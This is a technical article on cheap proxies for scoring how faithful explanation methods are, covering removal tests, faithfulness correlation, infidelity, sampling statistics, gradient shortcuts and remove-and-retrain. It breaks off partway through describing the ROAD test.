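# Cheap proxies for measuring how faithful explanation methods are

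## Faithfulness scores and where their cost comes from

Explanation methods try to explain how a machine-learning model behaves. They are needed because most modern models are neural networks, with millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read directly. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it tracks what the model actually does, and researchers compare methods by giving each one a faithfulness score. The most trusted scores take a lot of computation. Some require running the model thousands of times for a single explanation, and others require retraining it from scratch hundreds of times. Researchers often use proxies, which are measurements that take less computation, and hope that these rank the methods in the same order.

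Explanations come in several forms. An *input attribution* gives each feature of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) an importance score for one prediction. If a classifier rates the film review "slow start, superb ending" as positive, the attribution might be 0.6 for "superb" and −0.2 for "slow". *Training-data attribution* scores the training examples instead. If a bird classifier mistakes a heron for a crane, the highest score might go to a training photograph of a heron mislabelled "crane". Explanations can also be written in words. Researchers look inside a network for features, which are units or patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, and give each a short description, such as "dates in legal documents". A language model can also give reasons for its own output, such as advising a bank to refuse a loan because the applicant's income is too low.

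### Faithful and plausible

A convincing explanation can be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two. One of the paper's examples is a text generator that runs alongside a classifier and is trained on explanations written by people. It learns to write what a person would, but nothing in its training ties its explanations to the classifier's computation. The same concern applies to the reasons a language model gives for its answers.

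Jacovi and Goldberg also imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the silly-looking explanations would reveal the model's errors, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. For this reason, they ruled out human ratings, human-made "correct" explanations and user performance as measures of faithfulness.

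They also argued that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so for some inputs it will always differ from the model. They called for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, and a numerical score does this. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the scores are based on its behaviour. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) likewise defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

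### A removal test by hand

The most common tests of input attributions remove features and record how the output changes. For example, a toy spam filter might have four features and an output that starts at 0.1. A suspicious link adds 0.4. The word "winner", the word "prize", or both together add 0.5 in total. A greeting has no effect. A message with all four features scores 1.0.

Suppose two explanation methods disagree about this message. Explanation A gives the link 0.40, "winner" 0.25, "prize" 0.25 and the greeting 0. Explanation B gives "winner" 0.45, the link 0.40, "prize" 0.05 and the greeting 0. The test deletes the features one at a time in the order of their scores, first from the most relevant down and then, starting again from the full message, from the least relevant up. (A's tie between the two words does not matter, because swapping them leaves every output the same.)

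| Explanation and order | Full message | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, most relevant first | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| B, most relevant first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| A, least relevant first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| B, least relevant first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

The average represents the area under the curve of outputs. When the most relevant features come first, a good explanation makes the output drop sharply early on, so a lower average is better, which favors A. When the least relevant features come first, a good explanation keeps the output high for as long as possible, so a higher average is better, which slightly favors B.

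The two directions give different results because of the words "winner" and "prize". B's first deletion, "winner", has no effect while "prize" is still there. In the other direction, B deletes "prize" early. "Winner" then accounts for the whole 0.5, and B scores well because it keeps that word until last. This could not happen in a model whose features simply add up. The two averages would sum to the same constant for every ordering (the output with all features plus the output with none), so the same ordering would always score better in both directions.

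Such interactions are common in real networks. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared three attribution methods on image classifiers, filling the removed regions with content from random training images. Integrated gradients ranked first when the most relevant regions were removed first, and last when the least relevant were removed first. When they filled the regions with a diffusion model, an image generator that paints in plausible content, the two positions were reversed. They propose subtracting the most-relevant-first average from the least-relevant-first one. This gives A 0.24 and B 0.18, while a random ordering should score near zero, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes, which applies the same score to language models. Blücher and colleagues reported consistent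 rankings across 40 ways of filling in removed features. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tried more methods and more replacement values and found that the rankings were not fully consistent.

Even with the removal order fixed, what replaces the pixels can change which explanation method scores best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) scored three methods on images of handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored worst when noise replaced the removed pixels and best when blurring did.

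### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

A removal test uses only the order of the importance scores. Two other common measures use their sizes. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a subset size, remove many subsets S of that size, and correlate the importance an explanation gives to each subset with the drop in output that follows. With φᵢ for the importance of feature i and f for the model:

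faithfulness correlation = corr over S of [ sum of φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S removed) ]

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any random perturbation I of the input, for instance a shift towards a blank image or a noisy version of one:

infidelity = average over I of [ sum of Iᵢφᵢ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

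Lower infidelity is better. In the spam filter, removing a feature changes its value from 1 to 0, so I is 1 for each removed feature and 0 for the rest. Both measures can therefore use the same six pairs.

| Pair removed | Drop in output | Importance under A | Importance under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| link, "winner" | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| link, "prize" | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| link, greeting | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
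| "winner", "prize" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "winner", greeting | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| "prize", greeting | 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The correlation is 0.82 for A and 0.58 for B, and the infidelity is 0.042 for A and 0.068 for B, so A scores better on both measures. The two measures can also rank explanations differently. Doubling all of A's importance scores leaves its correlation at 0.82, because correlation doesn't depend on scale, but multiplies its infidelity by ten, to 0.42, which is worse than B's.

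Six pairs cover this model completely. An image has far too many subsets to cover them all, so Bhatt and colleagues sample them at random and acknowledge that the estimate may be inaccurate.

### The bill

In the general scheme that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes, an evaluator queries the model on perturbed inputs, or retrains it, and compares the response with the one the attribution predicts. The cost has a term for each:

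cost = (methods × inputs × perturbed copies × cost per query) + (retrainings × cost per training)

Comparing 8 methods on 1,000 inputs, with 100 perturbed copies of each input, takes 8 × 1,000 × 100 = 800,000 queries. At ten milliseconds per query, a reasonable figure for a small image classifier, that takes a little over two hours. At one second per query, which is closer to the time a large language model takes to write a short answer, it takes more than nine days.

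A hundred copies per image is a realistic figure, but a compromise. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) computes faithfulness correlation from 100 random subsets per image, each covering about 5% of the image's colour values. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues sampled 100 pixels per image because they found it prohibitive to perturb every pixel, even though each image had only 1,024. In removal tests, the amount of computation depends on the step size. Deleting a 224 × 224 image one pixel at a time takes 50,176 steps, while deleting 224 pixels at a time takes 224. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that larger steps need fewer forward passes but give coarser curves, which are harder to tell apart. Averaging over five random fillings multiplies the number of queries by five.

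The number of model queries does not always grow with the number of explanation methods being compared. In a removal test, the order of deletion depends on the explanation, so each method needs its own perturbed copies. Faithfulness correlation can use the same random subsets for every method, so one set of 100,000 queries provides all the model outputs needed to score all eight methods with simple arithmetic.

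The retraining term is zero for every test described so far, but it dominates in remove-and-retrain. This test deletes the top-scored pixels from every training image and trains a new model on what remains, so comparing 8 methods at 5 levels of deletion requires at least 40 trainings.

Each way of saving compute acts on a particular factor. Scoring 100 inputs instead of 1,000, or using 10 copies instead of 100, cuts the 800,000 queries to 80,000. A test without retraining removes the second term. Querying a smaller model makes each query faster, and at a tenth of a second per query the nine days shrink to about 22 hours. Researchers can also train an evaluator model, which predicts the label or the target model's output from any selection of features. They train it once and use it for all the methods they compare. For explanations in words, a query usually also runs a second language model,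 the scorer, which reads the explanation and judges or predicts behaviour from it, so the saving comes from using a scorer that needs less compute.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to produce the explanations, which is sometimes the larger part of the total. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that, on a language model with 8 billion parameters, one attribution took 0.31 seconds using the model's attention weights and 45.2 seconds using a method called Value Zeroing. For 1,000 inputs, that is about five minutes versus twelve and a half hours.

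### Proxy, reference and regret

A *proxy score* is a faithfulness measurement meant to reproduce another, the *reference score*, using fewer resources. The reference is a chosen standard, not the truth about the model, and another reasonable choice might rank the methods differently. Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity and two removal measures can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite ways.

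*Rank agreement* is how closely the two scores order the same methods. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which for n methods without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / ( n(n² − 1) )

It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. *DeepFaith* (2025), which introduces a trained explainer of the same name, reports scores on ten criteria. As an example, take deletion, the most-relevant-first test, as the reference (lower is better) and faithfulness correlation as the proxy (higher is better). Five of the methods scored as follows on one of the tasks.

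| Method | Deletion (reference) | Rank | Faithfulness correlation (proxy) | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (estimates each feature's average contribution) | 0.314 | 1 | 0.018 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepFaith (the trained explainer) | 0.356 | 2 | 0.217 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME (fits a simple model around the input) | 0.466 | 3 | −0.015 | 5 | 4 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the input) | 0.479 | 4 | 0.034 | 2 | 4 |
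| Saliency (uses the output's gradient) | 0.685 | 5 | 0.006 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Kendall's correlation instead takes the number of pairs that both scores order the same way, subtracts the number they order oppositely (*misrankings*), and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Here 6 pairs agree and 4 are misrankings, which gives 0.2.

Someone who only wants the best method may care more about *regret*, the gap in reference score between the proxy's top pick and the best method. The proxy picks DeepFaith, which scores 0.356, while the best method, Kernel SHAP, scores 0.314, so the regret is 0.042. A proxy that swapped only the top two methods and ranked the rest correctly would have a much higher correlation, 0.9, but the same regret. A proxy's correlation therefore does not determine whether it picks a good method.

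Correlations also depend on whether experiments are pooled. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from each explanation, scores the explanation by how well that predictor matches the model on new data, and compares this score with faithfulness correlation. The Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.628 with all experiments pooled and 0.452 within individual experimental cells. Pooling can make a proxy look more useful than it is for choosing between methods in a single setting. If every method does badly in some setting, both scores will be low there, which raises the pooled correlation.

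A proxy may be accurate enough to rule out bad methods but too imprecise to rank good ones, because its errors matter only relative to the gaps between methods' scores. Suppose a proxy reproduced each deletion score above with an independent random error whose standard deviation was 0.05. It would almost never reverse the order of Kernel SHAP and Saliency, whose scores differ by 0.371. It would reverse Kernel SHAP and DeepFaith about 28% of the time, and LIME and Occlusion, which differ by only 0.013, about 43% of the time. Methods that pass a first screening tend to have close scores, so the proxy is least reliable for comparing them.

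*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests a standard faithfulness score for explanations of a network's internals. It takes known circuits, sets of components that carry out a task inside a network, and damages them by swapping some of their components for others from outside the circuit. It then checks whether the score ranks the circuits in the same order as their behaviour on held-out data does. On one task, the score never ranked a damaged circuit above the intact one, but it misordered 4.5% to 18.2% of pairs of damaged circuits, depending on what replaced the activity of the components left out.

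## Scoring fewer inputs and fewer perturbations

The simplest way to cut the number of queries is to score fewer inputs. A method's average score over 100 inputs is an estimate of its average over all inputs of interest. The estimate's standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of scores across inputs and n is the number of inputs. If s is 0.3, the standard error is 0.03 with 100 inputs and just under 0.01 with 1,000.

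Two methods should face the same inputs. Some inputs give every method a low score, for instance because the model's output barely moves whatever the test removes, and a method that happens to draw more of them looks worse than it is. On shared inputs this effect largely cancels. If the two methods' scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r across inputs, the differences between them have variance

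σ² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂

If both standard deviations are 0.3 and the correlation is 0.78, σ is 0.20. With separate inputs, the correlation is zero and σ rises to 0.42.

### The chance of a reversal

Let Δ be the true mean difference between the better method and the worse one. Over n randomly chosen inputs, the average difference follows roughly a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation σ/√n. The sample puts the wrong method first when this average falls below zero, which lies Δ√n/σ standard deviations below the mean. So

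chance of a reversal = Φ(−Δ√n / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For a true difference of 0.02:

| Inputs | Same inputs for both methods (σ = 0.20) | Separate inputs (σ = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 32% |
| 271 | 5% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 7% |

Solving for n gives the sample size for a 5% risk, (1.645σ/Δ)², which is 271 on shared inputs and about 1,220 per method on separate ones. Halving Δ, the gap between the methods, quadruples both sample sizes. A small pilot run can provide an estimate of σ, but nobody knows Δ in advance, so it is practical to plan for the smallest gap that would matter.

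Comparing more methods raises the risk that the best one won't score highest. If the best of eight methods leads each of the other seven by 0.02, and each of those has a 5% chance of outscoring it, the total risk could be as high as 35%. Keeping the total below 5% means allowing about 0.7% for each of the seven, which takes about 600 inputs.

The normal approximation is poor when a few inputs dominate the average, as happens when researchers score circuits inside a network. A common score takes the change in output that the circuit reproduces when the prompt switches from one version to another, and divides it by the full model's change. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measures unfaithfulness as the distance of this ratio from 1. Most prompts of one type scored low, but one reached 20, and about 80 for some larger circuits. The paper traces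 such extremes mainly to division by a number near zero. Suppose the full model's output changes by 0.50 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, and the circuit is off by 0.05 on both. The unfaithfulness is 0.1 on the first and 5 on the second, and the average, 2.55, is far from both. Dividing the total error by the total change gives about 0.2 and prevents any single prompt from dominating because of a tiny denominator.

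### Which inputs to score

The formula above assumes random sampling, which gives an unbiased estimate. Stratified sampling first splits the inputs into groups, such as short and long texts, and then draws from each group in proportion to its size. This removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between groups. Suppose one method scores 0.12 higher than another on short texts and 0.08 lower on long ones, with equally many of each. Its overall lead is 0.02, and the difference between the groups accounts for 0.01 of the total variance of 0.04. Stratifying reduces the variance to 0.03, so keeping the risk at 5% takes 203 inputs instead of 271. If the methods' score difference is similar in both groups, stratifying barely reduces the number of inputs needed.

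Evaluators often score descriptions of neurons and other internal features mostly on the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that a test on these inputs alone measures only recall, the share of the feature's active inputs that the description covers. In their example, a neuron responds to pets, and the descriptions "pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall, although half of the animals leave the neuron inactive. Adding random inputs doesn't solve the problem if the top-activating inputs are still over-represented. The common mixture of top and random inputs failed the paper's sanity checks, which test whether a score falls when a correct description is made much too narrow or too broad.

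The bias can reverse a ranking. In this made-up case, the 5% of inputs that activate a feature strongly make up half of the sample.

| | Score on strong inputs | Score on the rest | True average | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Description B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.605 | 0.65 |

B is better, but A looks better on this sample, and a larger sample drawn the same way would only produce that wrong ranking more consistently. Weighting each input by p/q, its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the sample, corrects this. Strong inputs get a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and the rest get 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, which restores the scores of 0.52 and 0.605.

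With this correction, uneven sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people to label whether images contained a described concept, and correlated the labels with the neuron's activity. Most concepts are rare, and if one appears in 20 of 10,000 images, a random sample of 100 misses it 82% of the time. So the team used SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to guess where the concept appeared, sampled mostly images where both the guess and the neuron's activity were far from average, and applied the weights. This gave about the same error as uniform sampling while using a thirtieth of the labels.

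A sample chosen this way depends on the description, so two descriptions of the same neuron are scored on different images, and the comparison loses the advantage of pairing. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried sampling by the neuron's activity alone, which lets competing descriptions share the same images. This was less accurate than using SigLIP's guesses but much more accurate than uniform sampling.

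### Explanations that few inputs share

A small sample causes bias as well as noise in faithfulness measures that compare inputs with each other. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two such measures. Consistency is the probability that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that inputs to which an explanation applies get the same prediction, even if their own explanations are different. If a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra", consistency depends on the other photographs with that explanation, while sufficiency depends on every photograph that contains a zebra.

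The estimator for both works in the same way. For each sampled input, it finds the other sampled inputs that share the explanation (or, for sufficiency, to which the explanation applies), and takes the fraction of them with the same prediction. If there are no others, the input counts as zero. The estimate is the average over the sample, and its error satisfies

mean squared error ≤ 4/n + [ sum over explanations π of p(π) e^(−(n−1)q(π)) ]²

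Here p(π) is the fraction of inputs that receive explanation π, and q(π) is the fraction to which it applies. For the consistency measure, the two are equal. The first term bounds the variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n however many explanations there are. The second term bounds the squared bias, which comes from the zeros. With 1,000 inputs and 100 equally common explanations, the bound on the bias in consistency is below 0.0001. It rises to 0.37 with 1,000 explanations and 0.90 with 10,000.

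Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on decision trees that served as their own explanations, so that the true value was 1. A tree with 64 leaves, and therefore 64 possible explanations, needed very few samples. A tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples for the estimate to reach 0.9. (If all the leaves were equally common, the expected estimate would be 0.88.)

The bias differs between explanation methods, so it can change their ranking. On a film-review classifier, highlighting every word has a true consistency of 1, but the estimate was 0.0 because no two reviews in the sample were identical. Always highlighting the first word got an estimate of 0.37. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features, is perfectly consistent in theory because its importance scores determine the output, but its estimated consistency on census data was 0.02. Rounding the scores to one decimal place made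 many explanations identical and raised the estimate to 0.95. On a chess dataset, the same rounding left the estimate at 0.0, while keeping only the signs of the top five features raised it to 0.35. After rounding, however, the estimate applies to the rounded explanations rather than the original ones.

In some cases no sample is large enough to measure consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues describe one explainer that gives every input its own explanation, and another that gives the same explanation to pairs of inputs with opposite predictions. The first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.5. If there are infinitely many inputs, a finite random sample will almost surely never contain both members of a pair, so the two explainers look identical in the sample.

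### Fewer perturbed copies

The number of perturbed copies of each input matters less than the number of inputs. Suppose the difference between two methods varies across inputs with standard deviation τ, and a score based on a single random copy adds noise with standard deviation ω. With n inputs and m copies of each, the average difference has variance

τ²/n + ω²/(n m)

The second term depends only on the total number of copies, so for a fixed number of queries, using more inputs with fewer copies of each reduces the standard error. With τ = 0.2 and ω = 0.5, 10,000 copies give a standard error of 0.021 when split evenly across 100 inputs and 0.008 when split across 1,000.

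This assumes that producing the explanations takes no time. Otherwise, the most efficient number of copies is (ω/τ) × √(time to explain one input / time to run one query). If a query takes a tenth of a second, the best number of copies is about 53 for Value Zeroing, which takes 45.2 seconds per attribution, and about 4 for attention weights, which take 0.31 seconds.

Faithfulness correlation is a correlation across perturbed copies of an input rather than a simple average over them, and it is very noisy when there are few copies. If the true correlation is close to zero, the standard error for a single input with m random subsets is about 1/√(m − 1), which is 0.10 for 100 subsets and 0.33 for 10. Averaging over many inputs reduces this noise, and when two explanation methods are compared, using the same subsets for both cancels part of it.

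### One opposing explanation

A raw score can be hard to interpret because a removal score of 0.6 may be excellent for one input and ordinary for another, where almost any ordering of the features would get 0.6. Scoring many random explanations of the same input would show which is the case, but it multiplies the number of queries. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposed the quality gap estimate, which takes only two evaluations. It reverses the explanation's ranking, so that the most important feature gets the lowest importance score and the least important the highest, and subtracts the reversed explanation's score from the original's. A gap near zero suggests that the explanation is about average, and a large positive gap suggests that it is better than most.

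For removal tests, the quality gap is the same subtraction that Blücher and colleagues proposed, because reversing the explanation reverses the order of deletion. The gap also works with other kinds of score, but it can rank explanations differently from the original score. In the spam filter, removing the least relevant features first favoured explanation B, but A has the larger gap.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested how often the order changes on two small tabular datasets, where they could score every possible ranking of the features (3,628,800 rankings for an input with ten features). Kendall's correlation between the quality gap and the original score was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.74 on the other. Subtracting the average score of random explanations did as well only when the average covered more than six explanations. On image classifiers trained on ImageNet, the quality gap's correlation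 was 0.11 to 0.15 higher than the correlation from comparing with a single random explanation when the features were blocks of pixels, but only 0.02 to 0.04 higher when they were individual pixels. With faithfulness correlation as the original score, the gain was below 0.01, which they attributed to that measure being unstable.

These tests measure agreement with the original score, which takes only one evaluation, rather than with a reference that takes more computation. The quality gap therefore saves no computation for someone who only wants to rank methods by the original score, but it does for someone who wants to know how one explanation compares with the alternatives. The random baseline was also weaker than it had to be. If every explanation of an input were compared with the same random explanations, the subtraction would remove the same constant from each score and leave their order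 unchanged.

### Replacing perturbations with a gradient

A gradient can estimate the effects of many perturbations at once. The best-studied example concerns a model's internal components. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt, replace a component's activity with the value it has on a second prompt, and record the change in the output. Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching instead estimates each effect as

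estimated effect = (activity on the second prompt − activity on the first) × gradient of the output with respect to that activity

Two forward passes supply the activities, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component.

The estimate treats the model as a straight line around the first prompt. It fails when a component feeds into a function that has saturated, or flattened out. Suppose patching moves the input of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, from 6 to 0. The output falls from 0.998 to 0.5. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.015, about a thirtieth of the true change. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words, saturates in this way. The estimate can also fail when a component has two opposite effects. If its direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.90, the total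 is 0.10. If the estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues fixed the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes. For the second, they repeated the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the sizes of the estimates. They then checked the highest-scoring components by actually patching them. This check can find components whose effects the gradient had overestimated, but not important components with low scores, so they also patched random subsets of the remaining components to statistically limit how large a missed effect could be. In models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components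 with less computation than the other methods they tried.

The same shortcut works for input features, but it can distort a comparison between explanation methods. If we estimate the drop in output from removing a set of features by summing each feature's gradient times its change, then an explanation that scores each feature by that same product will match the estimates perfectly. It will get a faithfulness correlation of 1 and an infidelity of 0, regardless of how much the model's output actually drops.

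The spam filter shows the effect. With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, its two words contribute 0.5 × (winner + prize − winner × prize). When both are present, the gradient for each is zero, because removing either one alone changes nothing. The gradient explanation therefore gives the link 0.4 and everything else 0. Using the same six pairs as before:

| Explanation | Correlation with true drops | Correlation with gradient estimates |
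|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Gradient explanation | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The gradient estimate and the gradient explanation both miss the drop of 0.5 from removing both words, so the estimate doesn't penalize the explanation for this error. Other explanations that use gradients may share some of this advantage.

Integrated gradients reduces the saturation problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the sigmoid example, a fine enough average recovers the whole fall of 0.498. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits made of the highest-scoring 5% of connections. With integrated gradients, the median faithfulness on the type of prompt used to find the circuit was 0.90. With plain gradients, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3. Real patching gave a median of 0.94, but it was feasible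 for only one task on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

Gradient estimates can also vary more across inputs than exact effects do. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, while for plain gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean. Doubling this ratio quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same relative precision, which offsets part of the saving. Adding prompts also cannot remove the error from saturation.

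### Circuits found on different samples

The reversal formula treats each explanation as fixed, but a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets for each task and used integrated gradients to find a circuit in each. On average, two circuits for the same task shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 44% of inputs. This error rate varied less than the connections did, with a standard deviation of about 12% of its mean, so circuits with quite different connections can still get similar scores.

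Rewording the prompts appeared to do less harm, with an overlap of 80% and an error rate of 15%. But these averages don't cover the same tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not reword the prompts for subject-verb agreement, and in one model the circuits for that task were wrong about three-quarters of the time. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 80% over at least 100 resamples.

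Better procedures can reduce some of the variation. Wu and colleagues weighted each gradient by how much the component's activity changed at that step. Circuits found this way on different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated gradients, and often more, and were similarly faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports overlaps above 95% between repeated runs on image classifiers, but those runs used different random seeds, not different samples of images.

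Variation between kinds of prompt is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates for subject-verb agreement whose circuits in GPT-2 shared almost no connections. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three, and tested each variant's circuit on the other. They counted a loss of faithfulness as a failure only if it exceeded the sampling noise in the test sets. Both circuits passed in 43 pairs, one passed in 86, and neither passed in 7. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. On questions about the eighth object, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27. More questions about the first object would shrink the standard error without revealing this gap, whereas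 a sample stratified by position would include both kinds of question.

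## Testing input attributions without retraining the model

Some faithfulness tests train new models for every explanation method they compare. Avoiding this retraining can save far more compute than scoring fewer inputs. The best-known retraining test for input attributions is remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

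### Remove and retrain

An ordinary removal test gives a trained model images unlike those it was trained on. If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels may have been important, or the model may have failed because the grey patches were unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on similarly altered images reached 63.53%. So only about 13 of the 76 percentage points lost were due to missing information that retraining could not make up for.

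ROAR works as follows:

1. Train a model on the original images and compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and repeat the whole procedure for each explanation method.

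The steeper the fall in accuracy, the better the explanation method. A random ranking of the pixels provides a baseline.

Because training is partly random, Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each combination of method and deletion level. At that rate, comparing 8 methods at 5 levels requires training 200 models. They tested 18 methods on three datasets, and also ran the opposite test, which keeps the highest-scored pixels and deletes the rest. This required 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained models. ROAR also needs explanations for the training images, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million of those but only 50,000 test images.

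Surprisingly, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals) did no better than the random ranking. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared, which combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did much better.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, as one of the paper's examples shows. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which depended on the label, and deleted the other 12 first. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held steady until they began deleting the 4 informative features. They saw this as a reason to retrain, since deleting uninformative features shouldn't reduce accuracy. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise in the other 4,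 so the original model did depend on them. ROAR measures how well a new model can adapt to the loss of some features, which can differ from how much the original model relied on them.

### Leakage through the mask

Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn from the shape of the deleted region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so ROAR covers it in grey. A retrained model can still classify every image correctly from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy then doesn't fall, and the good explanation gets the worst possible score.

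They describe the leak using mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A provides about B. Let C be the class, M the mask (the map of which pixels the test deleted), and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that remains in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained model can be. For example, if two classes are equally common and half a bit remains, the best possible classifier is right between 75% and 89% of the time. On the right side, the first term is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the mask itself, and the third is what the mask would still add once the altered image is known.

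In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels add no information about the side once the mask is known, so the first term is zero. The mask fully determines the side, so the second term is one bit. If the filling is grey, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the filling blends perfectly into a plain background, nobody can infer the mask from the image, so the third term is one bit and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as it should be.

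The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on masks alone for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a classifier trained on full images. A small network could also tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error when the filling was the average colour, so a retrained model could easily use the mask.

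### Filling pixels from their neighbours

Rong and colleagues' solution is to make the deletions hard to see. Their test, remove-and-debias (ROAD), replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

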